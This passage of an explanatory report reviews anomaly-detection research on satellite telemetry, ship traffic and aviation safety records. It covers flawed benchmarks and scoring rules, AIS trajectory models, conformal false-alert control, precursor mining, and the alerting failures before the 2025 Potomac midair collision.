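| Mission 1, 6 channels | Unpruned | 0.148 | 0.894 |
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 |
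| Mission 1, all channels | Unpruned | 0.007 | 0.946 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Pruned | 0.050 | 0.870 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Unpruned | 0.188 | 0.986 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Pruned | 0.978 | 0.540 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Unpruned | 0.052 | 0.992 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Pruned | 0.058 | 0.964 |

On six channels of Mission 1, pruning removed nearly all the false alerts but also more than half of the true ones. In NASA's test it had lowered recall by only about five percentage points. The loss is less serious than it looks. The pruned version's F0.5 rises from 0.786 to 0.968 when only real anomalies count, so much of what pruning removed must have been planned events that engineers did not want flagged.

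The results for all channels are much worse, with corrected precision of only about 5% on either mission even after pruning. More channels give a detector more chances to be wrong, and because the channels are connected, a false detection often spreads to others that have nothing to do with it. The full sets also contain more events, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But Telemanom's precision on the small groups was also much worse when the researchers trained it on all the channels than when they trained it on the small groups alone. This matters because a real satellite may have thousands of channels.

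Simple methods beat the neural networks on Mission 2. On the full set, the best F0.5 (0.241) came from a rule that flags any reading more than five standard deviations from the channel's average. Telemanom did poorly because Mission 2's data has no clear repeating pattern and includes many commanded events that nobody could forecast from past readings.

### Results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 report higher scores on some of the same data, but their training data and counting methods differ.

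*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to monitor a new satellite from its second month, without labels. The system trains on one month of data, monitors the next, then trains again. For Mission 1 it compresses and rebuilds short stretches of telemetry, and for Mission 2 it measures how isolated a reading is from past ones. To set the threshold, it fits a curve to the highest 2% of past scores and estimates the level that only 1% would exceed. The threshold can change by at most 5% a month.

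With all channels, the system reached an F0.5 of 0.700 on Mission 1 (precision 0.852, recall 0.408) and 0.698 on Mission 2 (precision 0.721, recall 0.621). The best all-channel scores in the original European tests were 0.061 and 0.241. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the tests differed. The original tests used only the second half of each mission, while Alcarria and colleagues scored nearly all of it. They also merged detections less than six hours apart into one event, which spares engineers repeated alerts but can make a long stretch of false detections count as a single mistake.

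There are signs of this on Mission 2, where the system flagged about a fifth of all normal time, or roughly eight months of false alerts over the 40-month test. An engineer would soon stop looking at them. The researchers also chose a different type of model for each satellite after studying its complete record, which would not be available in the second month of a mission.

Other teams trained their models on labelled anomalies, as is done for a precursor model, but still to detect events rather than predict them. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry to a public competition that used Mission 1 and the corrected event score. The program summarises short stretches of each channel and measures how closely these resemble the shapes of known anomalies. Several layers of models then combine the results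 across channels.

The competition hid its test data but showed entrants their scores on 35% of it before the deadline. Allegrini and Pompei came first on that part, with an F0.5 of 0.931, and third on the remaining 65%, with 0.853. Another version of their program scored 0.856 on the first part but would have scored 0.900 on the rest, so choosing the version with the best score on the first part led them to a weaker one. The competition also treated planned events as anomalies, so the 0.853 does not measure how well the program finds faults.

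*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared methods trained with and without labelled examples. The best model trained with labels for Mission 1 learns which channels influence one another. With all channels it had a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.627, but with six channels its recall fell to 0.012. This pattern is the opposite of Telemanom's, and it may mean that a model trained with labels can make use of the extra channels. The Mission 1 result did not carry over to Mission 2, where the best such model's precision with all channels was only 0.243.

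These figures may be unreliable. The paper defines accuracy as the number of true alerts divided by the total of true alerts, false alerts and missed events. A precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.627 would give an accuracy of about 56%, but the paper reports 98%. The researchers probably scored the labelled models moment by moment and the unlabelled ones by event. The paper also reports identical results for one model on two datasets, which is probably a copying error.

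| Method | Learns from labelled anomalies | Data | Scoring | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned Telemanom (Kotowski and colleagues) | No | Mission 1, 6 channels | Corrected events | 0.786 |
| Pruned Telemanom (Kotowski and colleagues) | No | Mission 1, all channels | Corrected events | 0.061 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | No | Mission 1, all channels | Corrected events | 0.700 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | No | Mission 2, all channels | Corrected events | 0.698 |
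| Allegrini and Pompei | Yes | Mission 1, hidden test data | Corrected events | 0.853 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Mission 1, all channels | Uncorrected, unclear | 0.781 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Mission 2, all channels | Uncorrected, unclear | 0.279 |

### Flawed test data

Published results have overstated the performance of detectors for many kinds of time series, including telemetry, partly because of the test data. Wu and Keogh examined the field's popular datasets in 2021 and identified four flaws, which Kotowski and colleagues summarise.

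Many anomalies were so trivial that a very simple rule could find them as well as a complicated model. Anomalies were also far too common in many datasets, which raises precision and had made NASA's test optimistic too. Some labels were wrong, so a detector's correct output could be scored as an error. Finally, many recordings stopped when the machine failed, so a detector could score well on them simply by flagging more points towards the end.

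The European researchers tried to avoid these flaws. They spread the events over years of operation, repeatedly checked the labels, and left out the third satellite partly because its few anomalies were trivial. But some of the problem remains. On the 11 selected channels of Mission 2, a simple method that isolates unusual readings by splitting the data at random scored 0.949. Kotowski and colleagues explain that this set consists mainly of planned events with large, sudden jumps. The score therefore mostly measures how well the method detects planned events.

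### How point adjustment rewards guessing

Scoring rules caused even more trouble. If researchers score every moment separately, a detector that flags only the first minute of an hour-long fault counts as missing the other 59. That is too harsh, since one alert is enough to make an engineer look. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, explain that researchers introduced point adjustment for this reason. It gives a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any moment of it.

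For example, an anomaly might last from the third to the eighth of ten time points, and someone who knows nothing about the data might flag the fifth and the tenth.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous moments credited | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Normal moments flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 50% | 86% |
| Recall | 17% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight. The guess was not especially lucky, since the average F1 over all possible ways to flag two of the ten moments is 0.30 without adjustment and 0.83 with it.

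An anomaly that fills more than half the record is unrealistic, but long anomalies have the same effect in longer records. Suppose a record has 10,000 readings and one anomaly of 500, and a program flags 1% of readings at random. The program has a 99% chance of hitting the anomaly at least once. Adjustment then counts all 500 anomalous readings as detected. With about 95 false alarms, the program's precision is 84% and its recall is 100%. Without adjustment, its precision would be about 5%.

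NASA's researchers used a different rule from this form of point adjustment. They gave one point for each anomaly found, however long it was, and counted each separate false alert as one mistake. Random flagging does badly under that rule because it produces many separate false alerts. The rule's weakness was that a single alert that never ended would find every anomaly and count as at most one mistake.

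### Do the replacement scores work?

Researchers have since proposed many other scores. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) checked 37 scores, old and new, against nine properties that a sensible score should have. For example, finding one more anomaly should always improve the score, and raising more false alerts should always lower it. None of the 37 had all nine properties. None always fell when there were more separate false alerts, or repeated alerts about the same anomaly, although both take up engineers' time. The NASA team's version of F1 had only one of the properties, which was that finding another anomaly always improved the score.

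A score can fail this test and still be useful. Two of the nine properties, for instance, reward early detection, which the European engineers ranked low. But the result explains why two papers can rank the same detectors differently without either making a mistake. Wagner and colleagues propose their own score, in which the user decides how many false alerts one detected anomaly is worth, with a default of two. Other scores build this choice into a formula, where it is harder to see.

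*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacement scores more directly, by trying to get high scores from detectors with no information about the data, such as random noise. It ran them on 250 series from a public archive and on five other datasets, including NASA's, and counted how often they reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. With a single random attempt, they did so on at most 11% of the archive's series under any replacement score. By that standard, the replacements were a clear improvement.

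But researchers often train a model several times with different random starting points, or try many settings, and publish the best result. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, some of the scores failed badly:

| Score | Public archive | SMAP | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 98% | 85% | 77% |
| AUROC | 60% | 42% | 41% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8% | 5% | 5% |

The figures show the share of series on which guessing came close to the best real detector. Affiliation gives credit for alerts near an anomaly in time, so a single random guess typically scores 0.68 out of 1, and a few more tries can bring the score close to 1. Guessing averages an AUROC of 0.5, but when a series has only one anomaly, the score can fall far above or below that by chance. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision across all thresholds. For a random detector, it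 stays close to the share of readings that are anomalous, usually well under 1% in the archive, so extra tries raise it little.

Lyu therefore recommends scores that include precision, and asks researchers to report how many attempts they made. This is good advice for satellites, because whether engineers use a system at all depends on its precision. But even under VUS-PR, a popular precision-based score, guessing came close to the best real detector on 25% of series in one of the other datasets.

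VUS-PR can also inflate the score of random output. To avoid penalising a detector for being slightly early or late, it widens each anomaly by a range of margins and averages the resulting scores. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that random output scored 0.03 with no margin but 0.16 with margins of up to 128 readings. Their alternative measure sets a margin for each anomaly based on how much better the detector does than chance, and gives random output a score of 0.04.

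Many scores also fail to account for the number of separate false alerts an engineer would have to investigate. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *DQE*, compare two detectors that flag the same total amount of time, but one raises more separate false alerts. Eight of the ten established scores they checked rated the two detectors equally. Their own score gave 0.68 to the detector with fewer false alerts and 0.54 to the other.

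The inventors of these new scores also designed most of the tests that favour them, a practice Lyu's study was meant to correct. Independent tests may well reveal new loopholes in the scores.

Even with a better formula, a detector can score well without helping anyone find a fault if the test counts alerts about planned events, such as scheduled manoeuvres, as successes. Kotowski and colleagues therefore also published results for real anomalies alone. Their test data, the second half of Mission 2, contained nine real anomalies among hundreds of planned events, and none of the methods tested could pick out the anomalies accurately.

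## Ship traffic: learning normal routes and flagging departures from them

A coastguard officer watches a map of moving ships for the few that are in trouble or breaking the law. According to *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, only a few people monitor the 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels typically in the Baltic. These officers have less information than satellite engineers, who can look up which manoeuvres their colleagues ordered. A ship leaving its lane looks the same on the screen whether it is avoiding bad weather or going to meet smugglers.

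Most of the data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system designed to prevent collisions. Each ship's transmitter broadcasts its identity, position, speed, course and other details such as its destination, and other ships, shore stations and satellites receive the broadcasts. *Maritime Anomaly Detection* (Nielsen, 2025) explains that AIS is required on all passenger ships, on ships above 300 gross tonnage that sail internationally, and on cargo ships above 500 gross tonnage that do not. Reports arrive at irregular intervals and some go missing. The data may also be wrong, because crews can enter incorrect details, switch the transmitter off or send false positions.

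### Building a model of normal traffic

The simplest method divides the sea into squares and counts how ships have moved through each one. Suppose a square has 1,000 past reports: 600 from ships heading north-east, 395 from ships heading south-west, and five from ships on any other course. A ship heading north then has a probability of at most 0.5%. The anomaly score is usually the negative logarithm of the probability, which is higher for rarer behaviour, and the program can add the scores along a track:

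track score = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂) − … − log p(x_T)

Each x is one report, with its position, speed and course.

Counting works badly in squares with few reports. A Gaussian mixture replaces the counts with a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_KN_K(x)

Each curve N covers one common combination of position, speed and course, such as one direction of a shipping lane, and its weight w is that combination's share of the traffic. A kernel density estimate instead places a small bump, K, on each of the n past reports, y, and averages them:

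p(x) = [K(x − y₁) + … + K(x − yₙ)] / n

This method can follow a bend in a shipping lane that a few large curves would blur, but someone has to choose the width of the bumps.

Nielsen notes that studies comparing the two have generally found that both raise many false alerts and miss many anomalies, because their assumptions are too simple for real traffic. If a model scores each report separately, for example, a ship can sail up one side of a lane, turn round and come back down the other while nearly all its reports look ordinary. A more exact map of past positions would not fix this.

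A Bayesian network records which variables depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each. Four knots is a normal speed for a trawler but odd for a container ship in the same lane, and a network that links speed to ship type will score the two ships differently. Neural networks also benefit from knowing the ship type. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* reports better detection of contextual and collective anomalies when the model accounts for a ship's type and status, such as under way or at anchor.

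To judge a sequence of movements, *GeoTrackNet* (Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to predict each report of a ship's position, speed and course from the ones before it. In the paper's example, half the ships at a junction turn left, half turn right and none go straight on. A single bell curve fitted to those ships would peak straight ahead, where no ship went. GeoTrackNet therefore sorts positions, speeds and courses into narrow bins and gives each bin its own probability. It also compares each report with others from the same area, because in some areas even normal movements are hard to predict.

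One improbable report may only be noise, so GeoTrackNet looks for stretches of a track with too many of them. In Nielsen's version, the program marks a report if its probability is in about the lowest tenth for the area. For a stretch of n reports with k marked, it then calculates

expected false alarms = number of possible stretches × chance that at least k of n are marked

A track of 24 reports contains 300 possible stretches. A single marked report gives 300 × 0.1 = 30, which is too high to raise an alert. Six marked reports in a row give 300 × 0.1⁶ = 0.0003, which would raise an alert if the limit were 0.001. This calculation treats the reports as independent. However, a ship doing something harmless but uncommon will produce several improbable reports in a row, so false alerts may be more frequent than the formula predicts.

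Other systems compare whole voyages. In *STCAD*, Hage, Schiøtz and colleagues (2026) reduced a year of AIS data from Danish waters, with 6.89 billion messages from 38,026 vessels, to 453,712 voyages. They sorted these into 12 groups with a neural network and a clustering program, and flagged the 1.4% that did not fit any group. A watch team could check the resulting total of about 17 voyages a day, but that number depends on the threshold they chose, and they did not compare the flagged voyages with real incidents. They also discarded voyages shorter than four hours and positions that implied speeds above 40 knots. This is normal data cleaning, but it could remove a brief suspicious trip or evidence of a false position.

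### Fixing the false-alert rate in advance

An anomaly score of 30 means little to an officer, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. Conformal anomaly detection uses ranks instead, so the threshold becomes the share of normal tracks that the officer is willing to see flagged. Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, describe how it works. The program gives the new track and every stored track a strangeness score by comparing each with all the others. It then calculates the share that are at least as strange as the new one:

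p = (a + τb) / n

Here n is the number of tracks, including the new one, and a is the number that score higher than the new track. b is the number with an equal score, including the new track itself, and τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The system raises an alert if p is below the threshold.

Suppose four of 999 stored tracks are stranger than the new one, with no ties. Then p is between 0.4% and 0.5%, which is below a threshold of 1% and so triggers an alert.

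If the new track comes from the same kind of traffic as the stored ones, it is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of being among the strangest 1%. With 5,000 normal tracks a day, a 1% threshold would produce about 50 false alerts. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one officer more than eight hours. A 0.1% threshold would reduce the false alerts to about five a day.

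The guarantee holds even if the strangeness score is useless. A score chosen at random would flag 1% of normal ships and 1% of smugglers. The method also doesn't guarantee precision, the share of alerts that are true. If two of the day's tracks belonged to smugglers and the system caught one, only one of the 51 alerts would be true.

Much of the research is therefore about finding a better score. *Anomaly Detection of Trajectories with Kernel Density Estimation by Conformal Prediction* (Smith, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2014) uses a kernel density estimate. Laxhammar and Falkman score a track by its most unusual stretch, because averaging over a long voyage can hide a short detour. They also allow for how closely tracks are normally packed, since a gap that is ordinary in open water may be large in a harbour. A track's highest score cannot fall as the ship sails on, so the system can check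 it throughout the voyage without exceeding the chosen false-alert rate.

The method assumes that future normal traffic will resemble the stored traffic and that tracks are independent of one another. A new wind farm or a closed channel breaks the first assumption, and false alerts will rise until the system has stored enough tracks on the new routes. A storm breaks the second, because it can divert 200 ships on the same afternoon. *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) found that the alert rate on real vessel tracks stayed close to the chosen rate. This is encouraging for ordinary traffic, but officers may need the system most during disruptions.

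### Unusual ships and dangerous ships

A perfect model of normal traffic would still flag many harmless ships. *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) describes a system that flags unusual AIS reports to preserve them when compressing the data. On one day in Danish waters, it flagged only 3.5% of reports, but those reports came from 72 of the 94 ships. Flagging so many ships does no harm when the purpose is compression, but an officer could not investigate them all.

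Missed threats are harder to fix than false alarms. A smuggler can hide drugs on a cargo ship that keeps to its usual route and timetable, so its movements will not reveal the crime. A saboteur who knows that coastguards look for odd behaviour has good reason to behave normally. Better statistics cannot help when the movement data show nothing unusual, so officers also need other evidence, such as cargo records, intelligence reports or a patrol.

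A model that scores each ship separately will also fail to warn of an impending collision if both ships are following normal courses at normal speeds. Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, argue that existing methods tend to overlook near misses, and that rarity is a poor guide to practical importance.

### Testing without known incidents

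Public AIS data rarely show which ships were doing something wrong. Many researchers therefore alter normal tracks and test whether their system detects the changes, as *AIS-LLM* (2025) did by changing positions, speeds and courses. Hwang and colleagues use equations to define three kinds of anomaly: a sudden jump in reported position, an abrupt manoeuvre, and a close approach by a second, invented ship. A language model sets where each anomaly occurs and how severe it is, but the equations determine the labels. This makes the test repeatable, but it still shows only whether a detector finds the problems that the test's designers thought of.

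Another test swaps the identities of two ships, so that a ferry's track is labelled with a tanker's details. The movements are still real, and the test shows whether the model has learned how different ships behave. It gives little indication of how well the model would detect smugglers, who usually sail under their own ship's name.

Researchers can also ask experts to judge the flagged tracks, as Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues did for GeoTrackNet. This gives some idea of precision but not of recall, because the experts do not see what the system missed. Smith, in a later thesis on conformal detection, proposed measures for choosing between strangeness scores without labelled anomalies. These measures help with design, but a coastguard cannot use them to estimate how many real incidents the system would catch.

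Nielsen tested GeoTrackNet on a rare labelled dataset from the Technical University of Denmark and the company Terma, in which 25 of the 521 tracks are anomalous. At the usual settings, the model classified most of the anomalous tracks as normal. Nielsen had stopped training early and thought more training might have improved recall. The bigger limitation is that all 25 anomalies relate to a single collision. They include the tracks of coastguard vessels that came to help and ships that went round the scene, so many of the ships were acting correctly even though their tracks were unusual.

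### Alerts that the Swedish Coastguard checked

*Open Data for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (Abghari and Kazemi, 2012) describes a system that compared AIS reports with port timetables and pilot bookings in part of the northern Baltic. Most of its rules came from experts. One rule used six months of past traffic to flag a ship travelling to a port it did not normally visit. Abghari and Kazemi tested the system with working officers.

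The Coastguard used the system on 12 working days in April and May 2012 and evaluated 76 alerts against its own data:

| Reason for alert | True | False | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time differs from the port's | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| Ship has not informed the port | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Unusual trip only | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Unusual trip and another discrepancy | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 20 | 7 |

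Officers confirmed 64% of the alerts, or 71% of those they could check. An alert counted as "true" if the Coastguard's data supported the discrepancy; nobody assessed whether the ship was dangerous or breaking the law. Many arrival-time alerts probably arose because ships and ports used different time zones. For example, a ship sailing from Helsinki to Stockholm might report its arrival in Finnish time.

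By itself, the learned rule produced 13 alerts, of which seven were true. When the ship also had another discrepancy, nine of 11 alerts were true. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an unusual route is more useful as supporting evidence than as a reason on its own to call an officer.

Abghari and Kazemi also report 99% accuracy in a separate test. That test checked whether the program had applied its rules correctly to the data it had collected, so the result is weak evidence of the system's value to the Coastguard. In the week they used, the system raised an average of 58 alerts a day for about 142 ships travelling to or from the monitored ports. The officers in the trial evaluated about six alerts per working day. Recall was unknown because the Coastguard could not provide a list of suspicious ships that the system had missed.

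### Letting officers correct the model

Before the trial of the Swedish system began, officers pointed out that ferries kept triggering alerts for unusual trips and for failing to inform the port. This happened because ferry operators publish their timetables a month or more ahead, and ferries do not always appear in a port's daily list. Abghari and Kazemi then switched off both checks for ferries. Officers could also add ships to a watchlist, and the system treated any discrepancy involving those ships as a separate, high-priority alert.

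Such corrections are easy when each alert has a reason that an officer can understand. An officer can make a phone call to check an alert that a ship is not on the port's schedule, but a low probability from a neural network gives the officer nothing to check. Bayesian networks fall between the two. An officer who knows that trawlers now work in a certain area can find the relevant probability table and ask for a change, although a large network has too many tables for anyone to review them all.

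A model can also learn from officers' decisions. Laxhammar and Falkman suggest that officers label only the tracks that the system flags, since labelling every track would defeat the system's purpose. The system would store every new track except those an officer had confirmed as anomalous. This keeps the model up to date with little work for officers, but if the system misses a smuggler, it stores the smuggler's track as normal traffic. If the smuggler repeats the route often enough, the system becomes less likely to flag it.

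### Watching over undersea cables

Damage to cables in the Baltic has given this research a more specific purpose. Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, trained a model on cargo ship voyages there. The model compares each voyage with the shortest navigable route and measures changes in speed and course and the time spent near cables, all of which an officer could check on a map.

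The data consisted of 858 real voyages and 858 simulated anomalies. In the final test, the model caught 122 of 171 anomalies and wrongly flagged 38 of 172 normal voyages, with an AUROC of 0.837. Its precision was 76%, but about half the test voyages were anomalous. If one voyage in 1,000 were anomalous, the same error rates would give one true alert in about 310.

Some of the simulated ships roughly doubled their speed near a cable, and the model measures speed directly. Oliva and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, call the results a controlled stress test, and say that real anomalies are still needed. The speed increase is also a questionable choice of anomaly, since a ship dragging an anchor across a cable would be more likely to slow down.

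In January 2025, a British-led military force began Nordic Warden, an operation that uses AI and sensor data to detect when suspect ships approach areas of interest in the Baltic (Ruitenberg (2025), in *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia’s shadow fleet*). Starting with suspect ships makes the base-rate problem much smaller. If a system checks 4,000 ships and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 40 false alerts. At the same rate, a watchlist of 100 ships produces one. But a system limited to the watchlist will miss a saboteur whose ship is not on it.

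Finland is using undersea cables as sensors. Morales (2026), in *Finland deploys new system to detect threats to undersea cables*, reports that the system measures seabed vibrations and alerts the authorities and cable operators to suspicious activity. It could detect a dragging anchor even if the crew had switched off AIS, because it does not depend on the ship's position reports. But fishing gear and storms also shake the seabed, and officers may have only minutes to contact the ship once an anchor is close enough to detect.

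## Aviation safety records: searching for precursors, and the 2025 collision over the Potomac

Aviation safety staff have much fuller records than coastguards, and they know which past flights ended in an incident. They do most of their searching after the flight has landed. An alert directs a safety analyst to a past flight, or a whole route, that deserves a closer look. The analyst may have months to act, because the accident the alert could prevent would involve a later flight.

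### What aviation stores, and how fixed rules flag a flight

Flight recorders hold the most detailed data. *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (Janakiraman, 2017) used a European airline's recordings of more than 300 variables, sampled once a second, including airspeed, engine power and the positions of the pilots' switches. Airlines routinely search such recordings, a practice called flight-data monitoring.

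Pilots and air traffic controllers also report mistakes and close calls, mostly through voluntary schemes. Radar stations store aircraft tracks. Finally, there are records of alerts from TCAS, a system on airliners that detects the transponders of nearby aircraft. TCAS first warns the pilots of traffic, and if the danger grows it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them how to manoeuvre.

Each kind of record leaves something out. A report exists only if somebody noticed the problem and wrote it down. Radar tracks show how close two aircraft came, but not whether the pilots had seen each other.

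Flight-data monitoring relies mainly on fixed rules. If a reading breaks one, analysts call it an exceedance. A common rule for landings is

airspeed at 1,000 feet > target speed + tolerance

With a target of 135 knots and a tolerance of 15, the rule would flag an aircraft flying at 152 knots. A gust could push the speed over the limit for a moment, so Janakiraman counted only flights that stayed too fast for a nautical mile on either side of the 1,000-foot point. This works like a delay timer on a refinery alarm, except that no operator needs the alert in real time.

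These rules flag a lot of flights. Janakiraman describes an airline with 280 aircraft and about 1,000 flights a day that flagged about 900 incidents, not counting the mildest kind. That is too many for experts to explain one at a time. An exceedance also shows only that the aircraft was too fast, not what led to it.

### Finding the moments that came before an incident

Precursor mining is an automatic search for events that tend to lead up to an incident. The main difficulty is that the labels cover whole flights, not moments within them. An airline knows which flights were too fast, but nobody has marked the moment in each recording when things began to go wrong, so the program has to work out which moments were precursors.

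Janakiraman, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, used multiple-instance learning, which treats each flight as a bag of moments. The method assumes that a flight with an exceedance contains at least one moment that was a precursor to it, and that a normal flight contains none.

The program starts 25 nautical miles from the runway and takes a set of readings every quarter of a mile, or about 100 sets per flight. Janakiraman kept about 60 of the variables and removed airspeed and close substitutes, such as speed over the ground, because the program could otherwise have identified fast aircraft simply from their speed.

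A single moment is hard to interpret without what came before it. The neural network therefore carries a summary of the flight so far, and updates it at every step:

new summary = (1 − z) × old summary + z × proposed summary

The network calculates a separate number z, between 0 and 1, for each part of the summary. The closer z is to 1, the more of the old information the network replaces. This lets it retain a setting from several miles back while following quick changes in engine speed.

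From the summary, the network works out a probability p at each moment that the flight will have an exceedance. The probability for the whole flight, ŷ, is the highest of these:

ŷ = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_L)

Training compares ŷ with the flight's label y, which is 1 for an exceedance and 0 for a normal flight, and adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Suppose a flight has just three moments, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so that ŷ is 0.7. If the flight was normal, the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. Training reduces it by lowering the 0.7, then whichever probability is highest next, until all three are close to 0. If the flight had an exceedance, the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36, and training reduces it by raising the 0.7, while the other two probabilities can stay low.

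If an event is as common in normal flights as in fast ones, the normal flights keep lowering its probability over many flights. An event that occurs mainly before exceedances keeps a high probability, and the program reports it as a precursor.

### Results of the high-speed study

The airline's data covered about 15 months of flights by two similar Airbus models, and about 500 of those flights had the exceedance. Janakiraman trained the network on half the data, used 30% to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 20%.

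| Method | AUROC on test flights |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.984 |
| Without the extra layer after the memory | 0.979 |
| Without the memory | 0.945 |
| Older type of classifier, with recent readings added | 0.880 |
| Janakiraman's earlier precursor method | 0.828 |
| Older type of classifier, single moments | 0.798 |

Memory clearly helps, but the extra layer adds almost nothing. Janakiraman acknowledges that the comparison with the earlier precursor method is not quite fair, because that method was not designed to classify whole flights.

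The AUROC of 0.984 is excellent, but it measures how well the model identifies fast flights, which the airline's fixed rule already identifies. The model adds information about which moments were precursors, but that part has no score because nobody had labelled the moments. The evidence for the precursors is a close look at four flights and a follow-up check on one variable.

In one of the four flights, the readings were normal until about five miles from the runway, where pilots usually set the flaps for landing. Flaps add drag, which slows the aircraft. The crew set them late, the probability rose, and the aircraft was too fast at 1,000 feet. Janakiraman then checked flap settings across the data. About 85% of normal flights had their final flaps set a mile before the 1,000-foot point, compared with 12% of the flights that were too fast.

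Late flaps are strongly associated with landings that are too fast, but they would make a poor alert by themselves. If one landing in 200 is too fast, and late flaps precede 88% of those landings and 15% of normal ones, only about one late-flap alert in 35 would come before a landing that is too fast.

The model raised false alerts on two of the four flights. In one, the crew had set too high a speed about ten miles out, which is a real precursor, but the speed came down after they engaged the autopilot. A safety analyst might still want to know about that flight. In the other, the crew extended the flaps late, but the speed was normal. Janakiraman calls this second alert a true error of the model.

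### Why a precursor need not be a cause

The normal flight with late flaps shows that late flaps do not always lead to excessive speed. They could still be one of several causes, or a symptom.

In the last of the four flights, the speed setting and the engine speed were already too high about ten miles from the runway. The crew corrected the setting, but the aircraft stayed fast, and they extended the flaps late. Janakiraman suggests that the high speed may have delayed the flaps, which is plausible because pilots must not extend flaps above a certain speed. In that case the late flaps would be an effect of the high speed rather than a cause. A third factor could also cause both. For example, if a controller keeps an aircraft high and then gives it a short route to the runway, the crew may end up both fast and behind with their tasks.

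These explanations call for different remedies. If late flaps cause the excess speed, the airline should train pilots to set them earlier. If excess speed causes the late flaps, that training would achieve little, and the airline should look at the speed setting ten miles out. If the controller's instructions cause both, pilot training of any kind may be the wrong remedy.

The program's output is the same in all three cases, because it learns only which events occur together. Late flaps can warn of an exceedance without causing it, just as a falling barometer warns of a storm. But an airline that wants to prevent exceedances needs pilots who can explain what happened, or a trial in which some crews change their procedure and others do not.

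Precursor mining also needs a clear definition of the incident. Excessive speed is defined by a target and a tolerance, but American aviation had no agreed definition of two aircraft coming too close to each other.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

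The helicopter was flying south along the river on Route 4, a charted path that passed beneath the approach to runway 33, one of the airport's shorter runways. Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, set out the investigators' analysis for Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at Route 4's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. The aircraft collided at 278 feet.

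About two minutes earlier, the controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot said they could see it and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilots responsible for keeping clear. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching in the dark.

About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) warned its crew of traffic, and software in the control tower sounded a conflict alert. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked that instruction.

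Efforts to avoid false alerts had weakened the warning in the cockpit, and a failure to reduce them had weakened the one in the tower. TCAS gave the jet's pilots no instructions on how to manoeuvre, because its designers had suppressed such instructions below 900 feet to avoid nuisance alerts during routine landings. Conflict alerts were common in the tower and sounded the same whether the danger was slight or extreme. An older study that Homendy cites estimated that 81% to 87% of them were nuisance alerts. The controller still responded to this alert within about six seconds.

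The NTSB simulated a newer version of the collision-avoidance system, with manoeuvre instructions allowed down to 300 feet, and found that it cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. This is a strong argument for lowering the cut-off, but the NTSB could not tell from the simulations how many nuisance instructions airliners would receive near the ground. It therefore asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, to study whether a lower limit is feasible.

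### Who had the data

Records from before the collision already showed the danger. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters between October 2021 and December 2024. In these events, the aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically, according to Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

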